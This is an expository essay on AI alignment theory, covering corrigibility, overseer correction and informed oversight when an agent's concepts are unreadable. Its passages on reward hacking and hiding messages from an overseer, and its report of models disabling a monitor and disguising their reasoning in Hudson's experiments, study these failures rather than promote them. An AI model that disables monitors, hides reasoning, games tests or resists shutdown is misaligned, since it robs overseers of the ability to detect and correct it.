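# Corrigibility's basin of attraction when overseers cannot read the agent's concepts

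## Corrigibility, overseers and concepts humans cannot read

An artificial agent is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and, on more demanding definitions, helps them correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons a deployed system may need correction. The developers may specify the wrong goal, as when they reward a chatbot for answers that users like and later find that it flatters them. The system may learn the wrong lesson from its training examples and show this only in new circumstances. Or the developers may change their minds. How much harm follows depends a good deal on whether they can still change the system.

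Paul Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* (2017) that developers need not make an agent perfectly corrigible, because one that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. Part of this improvement comes from people noticing and fixing the agent's faults. That part is in doubt if the agent comes to represent the world in concepts that no human has, because overseers may then be unable to see its mistakes.

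### Two senses of corrigibility

The narrow sense goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which has the same title as Christiano's essay. The paper starts from a general point about agents that maximise a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes. Such an agent will usually score higher on U if it keeps maximising U, so it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off or give it another goal. It still has that reason if it learns that its programmers meant to give it another goal.

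Soares and colleagues asked four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. Finally, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it builds.

The mathematical model of Soares and colleagues covers only a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designer must decide how much shutdown should be worth to the agent. Suppose that honest work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that the programmers will press it half the time. By deceiving them, the agent can cut the chance of a press to one in ten, but its work is then slightly worse, worth 9. If shutdown is worth 0, honesty yields 5 on average and deception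 yields 8.1. Honesty is the better choice only when shutdown is worth more than 7.75. But if the agent can also raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, again reducing the value of its work to 9, doing so beats honesty when shutdown is worth more than 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that, in general, the agent has a reason to prevent the press if shutdown is worth too little and to cause it if shutdown is worth too much. In their simplest model they could choose a value that leaves the agent indifferent (10, in the example). They knew of no utility function that also met their other requirements, such as building only successors that obey the button too. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible, and Nayebi (2026) still uses the 2015 requirements as the definition of corrigibility.

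In the narrow sense, a corrigible agent does not resist shutdown or modification. Christiano uses the word in "the broadest possible sense". He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct any mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, keep effective control of resources, and make sure his AI systems keep doing all this. The list ends with "and so on", which leaves open what its items have in common. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, thinks a single intuitive property underlies them.

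A system that shut down immediately when someone pressed a button, but left its users with a false picture of what it had been doing, would be corrigible in the narrow sense but not the broad one. From here on, "corrigibility" means the broad sense. Because this sense includes keeping people informed, an agent whose reasons nobody can follow is already less corrigible, however readily it shuts down.

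### Overseers and the agents they judge

The overseer is the person or group, perhaps with machine assistance, that judges an agent's actions and can change the agent. Christiano developed this role in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. In the essay, a human named Hugh oversees an agent named Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate it if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that chooses this way is called approval-directed.

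Hugh does not have to rate anything, because Arthur predicts the ratings. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the Hugh whom Arthur imagines can have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would pass over a good move if Hugh would not think it good, whereas a goal-directed program could play it.

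Approval-directed agents belong to a wider class that Christiano calls act-based. An act-based agent acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about how the agent itself behaves, and has no fixed long-term goal of its own. It turns off at the press of a button because the overseer wants it to, so nobody has to balance payoffs as in the shutdown model. "Short-term" here refers to what someone would want to happen next after thinking about it for a long time. A forum note, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, illustrates this with the chess-playing program AlphaZero. Its long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move its network proposes without searching, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a very long search.

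Arbital's *Act based agents* says that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though they may be slower. It seems fine if a person needs days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds, but if people cannot understand how an action helps them, the agent does not take it. This rule would make the agent less useful, and it would resolve the worry about unreadable concepts only if overseers always knew when they had failed to understand, which they don't. *Approval directed agents* acknowledges that the overseer, Hugh, might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent trying to maximise his approval might find those actions and take them. Christiano replies that the internal steps of the agent, Arthur, should be approval-directed too, so that Arthur never looks for such errors. This deals with an agent that searches for gaps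 in Hugh's understanding, but does less about one that comes across them by accident.

Christiano's main proposal for making the overseer stronger is iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) designed it for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or understand well enough to judge. A human expert breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of the current agent, and combines the answers. Together they do somewhat better than one copy alone. The agent then trains on the team's answers until it can produce them on its own, and copies of the improved agent assist the human in the next round. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person can split the job into considering attacks on the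 servers, attacks on the routers and interactions between the two, then keep splitting until the question is whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. So the loop can work without an outside supply of answers, at least where someone already knows how to divide the problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that they did not test whether humans can divide up interesting real-world tasks. A person who lacks the concepts needed to divide a task may well fail to do it.

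### The basin of attraction

Weisstein's *Basin of Attraction* defines the term as the set of starting conditions from which a system evolves to a particular attractor, the state where it settles. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, and a nudge on the way down only delays it. If it starts outside the rim, or someone knocks it over the edge, it ends up somewhere else.

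Christiano uses the ball's position in the basin to represent the agent's dispositions. The bottom represents an agent that is fully corrigible and does what the overseer wants. He compares the basin to a crater, which one only has to land in, and to the floor of a ravine, which he contrasts with a balance beam. He concedes that this picture is simplified, because some small changes to a mind would still send it over an edge. The task is to design agents whose likely successors stay in the ravine.

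Two processes have to move an agent toward corrigibility, as the slope of a bowl moves a ball toward the bottom. The first is self-correction: an agent that knows the overseer's preferences only roughly can still know that the overseer would like it to know them better. The second is overseer correction, in which the overseer notices a fault and changes the agent. Either process can be stronger in some parts of the basin than in others. Where both are too weak, the agent can stop short of corrigibility, just as a ball that reaches a flat ledge slowly enough will stay there.

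### Ontologies and three kinds of gap

An ontology, as AI researchers use the word, is the set of concepts in which a mind represents the world. Suppose the people in a village have the concept "sick" but not the concept "bacterium". A visiting doctor knows that their cook carries typhoid bacteria without symptoms and passes them on with the meals, so he tells the villagers to keep her away from the food. In their ontology a person is either sick or well, and the cook has no fever and feels well, so the order looks like a blunder or an insult. The doctor could tell them that the cook is sick, which is false in their sense of the word. Or he could tell them that she makes other people sick, which is true but does not explain why washing her hands would help.

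The villagers have seen as much of the cook as the doctor has, and they have had years to think about her. Their problem therefore differs from two more common ones, too little evidence and too little time to think.

Sometimes an overseer lacks observations that the agent has. An agent running a warehouse may have seen on camera that a loading door is jammed, while the overseer sees only stock figures and cannot tell why the lorries are going round the back. She has the concept of a jammed door, so she would understand the reason if someone showed her the picture.

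Sometimes the overseer lacks the time to check the agent's work. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme), observes that a person considers several plans a second, and estimates that useful amounts of AI work would require billions or trillions of evaluations. No human staff could do that many. Even a single answer can take too long to check. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a weaker agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer, though smarter, cannot tell whether that part fits any complete solution, because she has not worked out the one the agent found. But she understands rows, columns and digits, so she could settle the question with a long enough search or by seeing the full solution.

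Sometimes the supervisor lacks the concept. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing nanotechnology and considers a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up for the example. The supervisor has no idea what it means, so her rating would have nothing to do with whether the plan is any good, and predicting that rating perfectly would not help. Giving her the raw data would not help by itself either.

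The discussion from here on concerns this gap in concepts. A concept counts as unreadable if the agent uses it to choose actions and the overseer neither has it nor can recover it from what the agent shows her. In practice the three gaps tend to occur together, because an agent is most likely to form a concept that humans lack when it has learned from more data than any human could read, at a speed no human could follow. The gaps in time and concepts are also harder to separate than the examples suggest, since people do learn new concepts given enough time, as the villagers could learn about bacteria. One of the main points of dispute is how far this holds for concepts much stranger than bacteria.

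### Translating between ontologies

Researchers first encountered the problem of mismatched concepts inside a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent's physics is replaced with quantum mechanics, where atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the agent has a better model of the world but no longer has a well-defined goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

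Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function on the states of O₀. De Blanc's remedy was a map φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over several. The agent can then score a new state by translating it with φ and applying U to the result. De Blanc chose φ, together with a second map from O₀ to O₁, so that each model could be used to predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible through the translation.

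He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five squares. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal stayed the same, with the right-hand end scoring 1 and every other square scoring 0.

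de Blanc remarks that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information. For the two ends this is true. But the middle square, put into the four-square ontology and back again, comes out as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and as each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36. The old ontology has no place for it, so the translation smears it out. That did no harm because the goal concerned the end of the corridor. If there had been a trapdoor in the middle square, the map would have blurred the one distinction that mattered.

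Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, posed this difficulty as a research problem called ontology identification, which is how to find the concepts used in a goal within a world model that has a different ontology. Their example is an agent whose task is to produce diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that this goal is useful because diamond has a crisp definition, carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, so one can study the translation without first having to define human values. The translation still requires finding what corresponds to carbon atoms in a model that may not contain atoms.

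Between an overseer and an agent the position is worse than in the corridor. De Blanc could write down both ontologies and compare them. An overseer has only her own, and must rely on a translation, a map from states of the world as the agent represents them to states as she represents them, whose starting side she cannot inspect. (Christiano later took up a close relative of this difficulty as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer.)

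An overseer can correct an agent whose concepts she cannot read only if translation between their concepts works in both directions. What the agent expects an action to do has to reach her in her own concepts, including whatever would make her object. Her objection then has to get back to the agent and change the part of it that went wrong. Self-correction has the same problem, because an agent that tries to do what she would prefer must work out what she would prefer about states of the world that she has no words for.

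## Why a roughly corrigible agent is expected to become more corrigible

### Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano's 2017 argument begins with the observation that most agents pass their own preferences on to the agents they build. If a trading program with the goal of growing its account writes its own replacement, it will give the replacement the same goal, including any mistakes in it. When an agent has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, Christiano would expect the distortion to persist across generations of agents, or to get worse if each generation also copies its values badly.

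He thinks corrigible agents are an exception. Suppose an overseer wants accurate, fairly short reports, but her agent mistakenly believes she wants them as short as possible. If shortness has become the agent's own goal, learning that she cares more about accuracy gives it no reason to change. If its goal is to do what she wants, and shortness is only its current guess, learning this gives it a reason to write longer reports.

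Christiano assumes an act-based agent, which considers the overseer's preferences about its own behaviour. If she is unhappy on average with how corrigible a well-meaning act-based agent is, it has by construction misjudged what she wants.

Christiano's next premise is that the agent needs only a rough model of the overseer. It can be wrong about the reports and still predict that she would rather it were right about them. It can also predict that she wants the off button to work without knowing her well. Christiano thinks it can predict about as easily that she would object to being misled, though other researchers dispute this. So when the agent builds or helps train a successor, it tries to give the successor her preferences rather than its own faulty copy of them.

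A second agent might make the opposite mistake and think the overseer wants reports as long as possible. It too can predict that she would like the mistake fixed. Both agents therefore move toward what she wants, though they start on opposite sides of it. If they had instead adopted short reports and long reports as goals, they would keep those goals. This is why Christiano thinks that a whole neighbourhood of starting points lies in the same basin of attraction, and that developers only have to get close enough.

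He relies on this most in iterated amplification, where each round can introduce small errors. He expects the agents to keep correcting this drift unless it grows large enough to disrupt their corrigibility. If he is right, developers can treat failures as discrete events and worry less about slight perturbations.

A roughly corrigible agent can be expected to become more corrigible only if it keeps treating its idea of the overseer's values as a guess. In a 2018 exchange under Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano distinguished two questions that an agent could try to answer. If it asks which behaviour is best according to values V, it will see no point in learning more about the overseer, because V is already the standard. It has a reason to learn more if it instead asks what it should do given that V is its best guess about her values. Christiano added that being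 uncertain about V is not enough, because the agent cannot tell what would count as useful evidence unless it also represents V as supposed to be her values.

These premises give the agent a motive to improve, but it still has to find out where it is wrong. It can ask the overseer, watch how she reacts or show her a draft, but each method works only as well as she understands what she is responding to.

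### What the argument leaves out

Christiano calls the argument "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind would still send it out of the basin. He also sets aside robustness, which is whether a trained system keeps behaving well in situations unlike its training. His claim that the agent can predict the overseer mostly concerns situations like those in training. For unfamiliar situations, he hopes to use adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system fail and train on those too. He concedes that learned corrigibility can also fail in those situations, so it cannot be relied on to protect against such failures.

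This exception matters a good deal when the overseer cannot read the agent's concepts. The agent learns what she wants from cases she could judge, so its training leaves out cases that she cannot judge because they depend on a concept she lacks.

Dai raised a different difficulty in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The process moves the agent toward the overseer's preferences, but those may be distorted too. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, or have no interest in arguments against her moral beliefs. Dai treats the overseer and her agent as a single larger agent with a distorted version of her true values. Concluding that this larger agent is safe seems to require a second basin, around human values. But if that basin existed, developers could aim at human values directly and would have less need for corrigibility. One reply to Dai suggested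 that both basins may be very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others, so that people who took enough care would stay inside.

Dai's objection applies even when the overseer understands everything the agent does. Unreadable concepts strengthen the objection, because the overseer may have no settled preference about things she has never been able to think about, and then it is unclear what the agent is supposed to converge on.

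### Harms's version

Max Harms also argues for a basin, but in his version people make most of the changes that move the agent toward corrigibility. In *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), he proposes training an AI system with corrigibility as its only goal. He argues that nearly all useful goals give an agent a reason to resist modification, and that corrigibility is one of the very few that do not. An agent that is almost corrigible should therefore "assist, rather than resist" when its creators try to make it more corrigible, and should become truly corrigible over many rounds of modification.

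The creators would go slowly, looking for situations in which the agent misbehaves and training on those. Harms says the people who built the agent must understand corrigibility and want the agent to become more corrigible. He rejects part of Christiano's reasoning, since he doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically when developers train a system to satisfy people's local preferences. He also says that as an agent learns to be effective in general, it may learn to protect itself and so become less corrigible. In 2024, Harms did not know whether this effect would outweigh the tendency to become more corrigible.

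No experiment has settled this. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, call the basin a hypothesis and propose a way to test it. Researchers would train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible, then see whether they stay that way as further training makes them more capable. Here the agent does some of the work again, because a model trained to empower the people in charge of it might find it useful to get better at doing so. (Harms has since come to doubt parts of the basin picture, and Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that testing will run out of visible faults before it reaches the serious ones.)

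### What each kind of correction needs

Christiano's essay relies mainly on self-correction and Harms's mainly on overseer correction, though each includes some of both. The two processes have different requirements, so unreadable concepts affect them differently.

Suppose an agent that runs a city's water supply has learned to track a pattern, P, in thousands of pressure readings. Engineers have no word for P. The agent lets P rise because this saves electricity. The overseer would object if she understood P, but she sees only clean water and a lower bill.

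Correction by the overseer fails at once because she cannot object to something she hasn't noticed. Even if she learned from a burst main that something was wrong, she would not know which part of the agent's reasoning to change, and she might forbid the wrong thing.

The agent can correct itself without her understanding P, as long as it can predict what she would think about it. If the agent knows that a high P leads to burst mains ten years later, it can predict that she would object to a high P, because it knows how she feels about burst mains. It may also predict that she would want to hear about any important pattern she cannot see, and look for a way to explain this one. But everything it knows about her preferences comes from things she could react to, and she has never reacted to P. If P matters in a way that doesn't affect the bills, the mains or anything else she has judged, the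 agent must rely on its own extrapolation.

Unreadable concepts therefore interfere with overseer correction directly, but affect self-correction only through the agent's model of the overseer. This makes the basin argument more vulnerable when it relies on people finding and fixing faults, as Harms's version mostly does. Christiano's version can survive the loss of overseer correction if the agent's model of the overseer extends well to cases she has never judged. The 2017 essay doesn't show that it would. It argues that an agent can predict simple facts about the overseer, such as that she wants the off button to work, but a preference about P may not be simple.

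### Which mistakes count as incorrigible

One might think that the water agent is already incorrigible, since it is doing something its overseer would forbid and she cannot find out. Christiano would probably disagree, to judge by his discussion with Dai under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*

Dai imagined a user asking an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into a bank undetected, not knowing that this is against the user's morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence rather than corrigibility. He said nobody can avoid such failures in general, but he thought this case was easy enough that a competent agent would get it right. The same hack would be incorrigible if the agent had made it undetectable because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it had scaled back its usual ways of informing people or asking for feedback.

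The distinction therefore depends on why the user didn't find out. Christiano draws it there because undermining correction takes a positive act, and he thinks developers have a much better chance of preventing such acts than of preventing ignorance. His plan requires the agent to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, researchers to work out whether and in what sense this creates a basin, and the agent to be competent enough to be inside it. He thought that hacking a bank through ignorance was "not nearly severe enough" to knock an agent out of the basin.

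The exchange also shows how an honest mistake about the user's values can make an agent incorrigible. Suppose the agent maximises an approximation of those values. If it models the user well enough, it will foresee that she would correct the approximation if she saw it, and that this would be a loss as measured by the approximation. It then has a reason to hide what it is doing. Christiano's remedy is to build corrigibility into every step of the agent's reasoning. For example, an agent making toast should never ask just for the fastest way to make it, but for the fastest way to make it corrigibly, or for the fastest way along with its pros and cons.

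The water agent is corrigible by this test. It chose P for reasons other than P being hard to see, and it hasn't cut back on its reports. But the overseer learns no more than she would if the agent had hidden P on purpose, so she sends no correction. Christiano's test assesses what the agent is trying to do, not whether anyone fixes its faults, so an agent can pass at every step while unseen faults accumulate.

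Dai doubted that the agent would start out competent enough. Christiano had proposed breaking tasks into small pieces to protect the overseer from inputs that might manipulate her. Dai argued that much of what a person knows about being helpful is intuitive, and that she can use it only when she considers a request as a whole. An overseer who sees only fragments would become too literal, and an agent trained on her judgments would understand users less well than she does. Christiano accepted that this was relevant to his plan, mostly to whether the agent would be competent enough to start inside the basin.

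### A toy model with two kinds of error

How much do invisible faults matter if the visible ones keep getting fixed? The toy model below is an original illustration, and neither Christiano nor Harms uses it. It divides the agent's errors into readable error R, which the overseer can recognise, and unreadable error U, which she cannot. At each round of training the two change as follows:

R′ = (1 − k)R + a

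U′ = (1 − p)U + b

Here k is the share of readable error that is fixed each round, and a is the amount of new readable error added. For unreadable error, p is the share that disappears each round, and b is the amount added. Unreadable error disappears mainly because the agent predicts the overseer's preferences well enough to fix it unprompted.

Let k be 0.5 and a be 1. Readable error stops changing at R = a/k = 2, where the amount fixed equals the amount added. It ends up there from any starting point, so the agent is in a basin with respect to readable error. Let b also be 1. If p is 0, nothing removes unreadable error, so it grows by 1 each round without limit. If p is 0.1, it settles at b/p = 10.

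| Round | R (k = 0.5) | U (p = 0) | U (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.19 | 5 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 10 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 20 | 8.78 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 50 | 9.95 |

The overseer sees only the column for R, where errors fall from 8 to about 2 over the first ten rounds, so she concludes that the agent is converging. If p is 0, total errors have risen from 8 to 12 over the same rounds.

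Even a little self-correction keeps unreadable error bounded, but the bound may be too high to keep the agent corrigible. Suppose the agent stops being corrigible once unreadable error passes 15. With p at 0.1, the error never gets that high. With p at 0.05, it approaches 20 and passes 15 in the 28th round. Christiano's advice to think of failures as discrete events suits readable error, which shrinks back after every disturbance, but not an error that grows a little each round until the agent leaves the basin.

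The model is crude because it treats errors as amounts that add up, when in practice many would be harmless or cancel out, and because it keeps all four numbers fixed. As an agent becomes more capable, b might rise because the agent forms more concepts that people lack. But p might rise too, since Christiano expects a smarter agent to be better at predicting its overseer. The overseer can also learn some of the agent's concepts, which would turn unreadable error into readable error. If she cannot, the outcome depends on whether p keeps up with b.

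### Deferring because the overseer knows better

An agent might also accept correction because it thinks the overseer knows something it doesn't. The standard model of this is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. In the game, an AI assistant and a human both want whatever is best for the human. The assistant can act, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide.

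Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the overseer, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. Acting at once and shutting down are both worth 0 on average. If the assistant waits for her decision, she will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The assistant therefore defers to her, even without being trained to respect the off switch.

But this reason weakens as the assistant learns. Suppose she makes the wrong call one time in ten. If the action is equally likely to be good or bad, waiting is worth 4 and acting 0. Once the assistant has watched her long enough to be 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 8.5, so it stops asking. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models two agents that update their beliefs from noisy observations of a human. When the human was not perfectly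 rational, the agents lost their corrigibility as they became certain of what she wanted.

A better model of the overseer makes the agent more corrigible in Christiano's argument but less corrigible here. His act-based agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to, and her preference remains even if the agent is certain about everything else. In the same essay, he warns against agents that accept correction only as a means to long-term values they share with the overseer. If the values differ slightly, or the agent infers them slightly differently from how she would on reflection, the two become adversaries.

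The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025). In their version, each side gets its own observation of the state of the world, which may be incomplete. They then looked for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

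Their main example concerns deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works either on 1.0 only (legacy code) or on 2.0 only (modern code), again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

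| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running code, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of -1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is 2, so the pair's average payoff over both versions is 1. This rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of strategies does as well. So even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best assistant sometimes acts without her approval.

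Garber and colleagues also consider the case where one side's observations are redundant, meaning that they carry no information about the state beyond what the other side's observations contain. Their Proposition 4.3 shows that some optimal pair of strategies has the assistant always wait if its own observations are redundant, and some optimal pair has it never wait if the human's are. When one side knows everything the other knows, that side can therefore make all the decisions, even if neither knows the full state of the world.

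This is a problem for basing corrigibility on an overseer's superior knowledge, because an agent with concepts she lacks is likely to know more than she does about what its actions will do. The agent might still defer to her about what she wants, since in this framework her preferences can be part of the state and she may be the only one who observes them. But that reason to defer disappears once the agent has learned her preferences. It also fits P poorly, because she has no observations of P to offer.

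In these games, giving the human more information can make her better off but lead the assistant to defer to her less. Garber and colleagues give a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

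If the assistant can send its whole observation, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. If it can send only part, being able to send more sometimes makes it defer less. In the model, the human understands every message. But for an overseer who lacks the concept, a complete message about P is no better than a partial one, so the result for complete communication doesn't apply until somebody finds a translation.

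These results are limited in two ways. The optimal strategies by definition give the human the highest payoff, so an assistant that follows one and goes ahead without asking is serving her well if the payoff captures what she cares about. Garber and colleagues say it may not. Each game also lasts a single round, so it cannot represent an agent that improves over many rounds of correction. The results show that an overseer's knowledge is a poor basis for deference, but they don't count against an agent that defers because its overseer wants it to.

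### Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a recipe for building an agent that has no reason to resist correction, whatever the agent or its overseer knows. The recipe works with almost any goal.

In Hudson's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that may send a shutdown request. A detour passes a button that disables such requests. If the agent is allowed to ignore requests, it will take the direct route and ignore them. If its designers forbid ignoring them, it will take the detour and press the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it will wait near the tile for a request.

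The transformation starts by giving the agent a free choice, with every action, between accepting and refusing any update to its goal (shutdown counts as one). Since refusing costs nothing, the agent has no reason to pay for the detour. Next, Hudson changes what the agent gets rewarded for. Each action earns, at the moment the agent selects it, the value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent were to refuse all updates. The agent gets this reward whether it refuses or accepts. Finally, accepting earns a small bonus, δ. In symbols, the reward for action a in state s is

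Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses,

where Q is the total future reward that the original goal would lead one to expect. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it has no stake in what its later self will want.

For illustration, suppose the target is worth 10, the detour reduces the payoff by 1, the chance of a shutdown request is one half, and δ is 0.1.

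| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent does best to go straight ahead under either goal, but the transformation changes its best response to an update from refusing to accepting, so it now does what the designers wanted. Hudson proves that the transformation yields a corrigible goal whenever the original goal places no value on the agent's goals in themselves, and that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has.

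Hudson tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found plans to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

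After the transformation, the models still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, about as often as before. As Hudson intended, it had removed their resistance to correction but not the cheating. The monitor detected the cheating 99.9 per cent of the time. If the monitor had been unable to detect cheating, the models would have kept cheating despite being willing to shut down.

The transformation still depends on a well-informed overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* relies on the original goal to keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown. It also warns that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and may do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

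The transformation doesn't produce self-correction either, because the agent accepts updates but has no reason to seek them. Hudson had reason to design it that way. In another grid experiment, an agent picked fruit and received an update if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. When the experimenters offered a large reward for updates, the agent often walked past ripe fruit beside it to pick unripe fruit under supervision and get updated. Christiano wants something between these, an agent that seeks correction because the overseer would want it to, but no reward formula yet captures that.

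Hudson's treatment of successors leaves a similar gap. It extends the transformation so that an agent also avoids building incorrigible agents, provided its designers can say which actions would create one. The successors would then accept updates, but they need not understand the overseer any better than the agent did. In Christiano's argument, successors move toward the bottom of the basin because this understanding grows.

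Hudson's method is most useful to Harms's version of the argument because it offers a way to secure the premise that the agent won't resist. In the toy model, it stops the agent from lowering k by evading or blocking its overseer, but it doesn't raise p. If the water agent had a transformed goal, it would switch off as soon as the overseer asked, but it would keep letting P rise until then.

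## What an overseer must know to give useful feedback

The water agent's overseer cannot correct it because the agent knows something about its actions that she doesn't. She could do her job if she knew only what bears on how good those actions are. Christiano's 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem* describes the difficulty of getting that knowledge to an overseer.

### How a smarter overseer can know less

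In Christiano's set-up, an agent A receives a task x and produces an output y. An overseer B looks at both and gives A a score, and training adjusts A to maximise that score. B wants A to maximise U, the true value of y, but training responds only to the score.

B's score can differ from U, but Arbital's *Informed oversight* requires it to be an efficient estimate of U relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict where the score is wrong. Suppose B would give 7 to each of two essays whose true values are 5 and 9. If A cannot tell which is better, it cannot exploit B's mistake, because as far as A knows, both are worth 7. If A can tell, it can submit the worse essay without lowering its score, and will do so if that essay is easier to write.

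B may fail to meet this condition even if she is smarter than A, because A may have had a thought in reaching y that B never has, as with the partial Sudoku solution.

Christiano's main example is plagiarism. B wants A to write an original critical essay, and A has a library to draw on. Suppose the library holds a million books, B has time to look at a hundred, and A copied its best pages from one. B may be a much better critic than A, and she would recognise the copying at once if someone handed her the right book, but the chance that it is among her hundred is one in ten thousand. The pages read well, so she gives them a high score. Christiano makes the same point about an AI that paints. B may be unable to judge whether a picture is original without knowing how A produced it and which pictures influenced it.

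Sometimes B cannot tell from y whether A did what she wanted. In another of Arbital's examples, B wants pictures of cats that carry no hidden messages, but a picture with a well-hidden message looks like any other. B has to give both kinds the same score, so she either rewards A for hiding messages or fails to reward it for leaving them out.

### The oracle model

Christiano also gives a mathematical version of the problem. An oracle, O, turns any string into another string that looks random. Anyone can get O's output for a string they already have, but nobody can work back from an output to the string that produced it. (Hash functions such as SHA-256 behave much like this.) B can apply the rule that determines y's value, but not its exception, which is that y is bad if it equals O(zxx) for some string z, where zxx is z followed by two copies of x.

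In a simplified version, U is 1 if y passes a test that B can run, 0 if it fails, and −1 if y equals O(zxx) for some 100-bit z, regardless of the test result. Outputs are much longer than 100 bits, so an honestly produced y almost never matches one of the forbidden strings by accident. A can cheat by picking a z, asking the oracle for O(zxx) and submitting the answer if it passes the test. If it fails, A tries another z. Each attempt takes only one query.

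B sees only that y passes. To find out that it deserves −1, she would have to try every possible z, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Even a million times as many queries as A can make would hardly help. She also can't list the forbidden strings in advance, because they change with x. She gives an honest y and a cheat the same score, so A will learn to cheat if cheating is even slightly easier.

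The string z corresponds to the title of the copied book. A had z from the start, and B could settle the question with one query if she had it too.

Arbital describes a close variant in which A is supposed to choose y at random and B cannot tell whether it did. B could reward A for choosing in a provably random way. Arbital concedes that this trick does not carry over to very different problems. For example, an essay or a schedule for a city's pumps should not be random.

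### Attempts to inform the overseer

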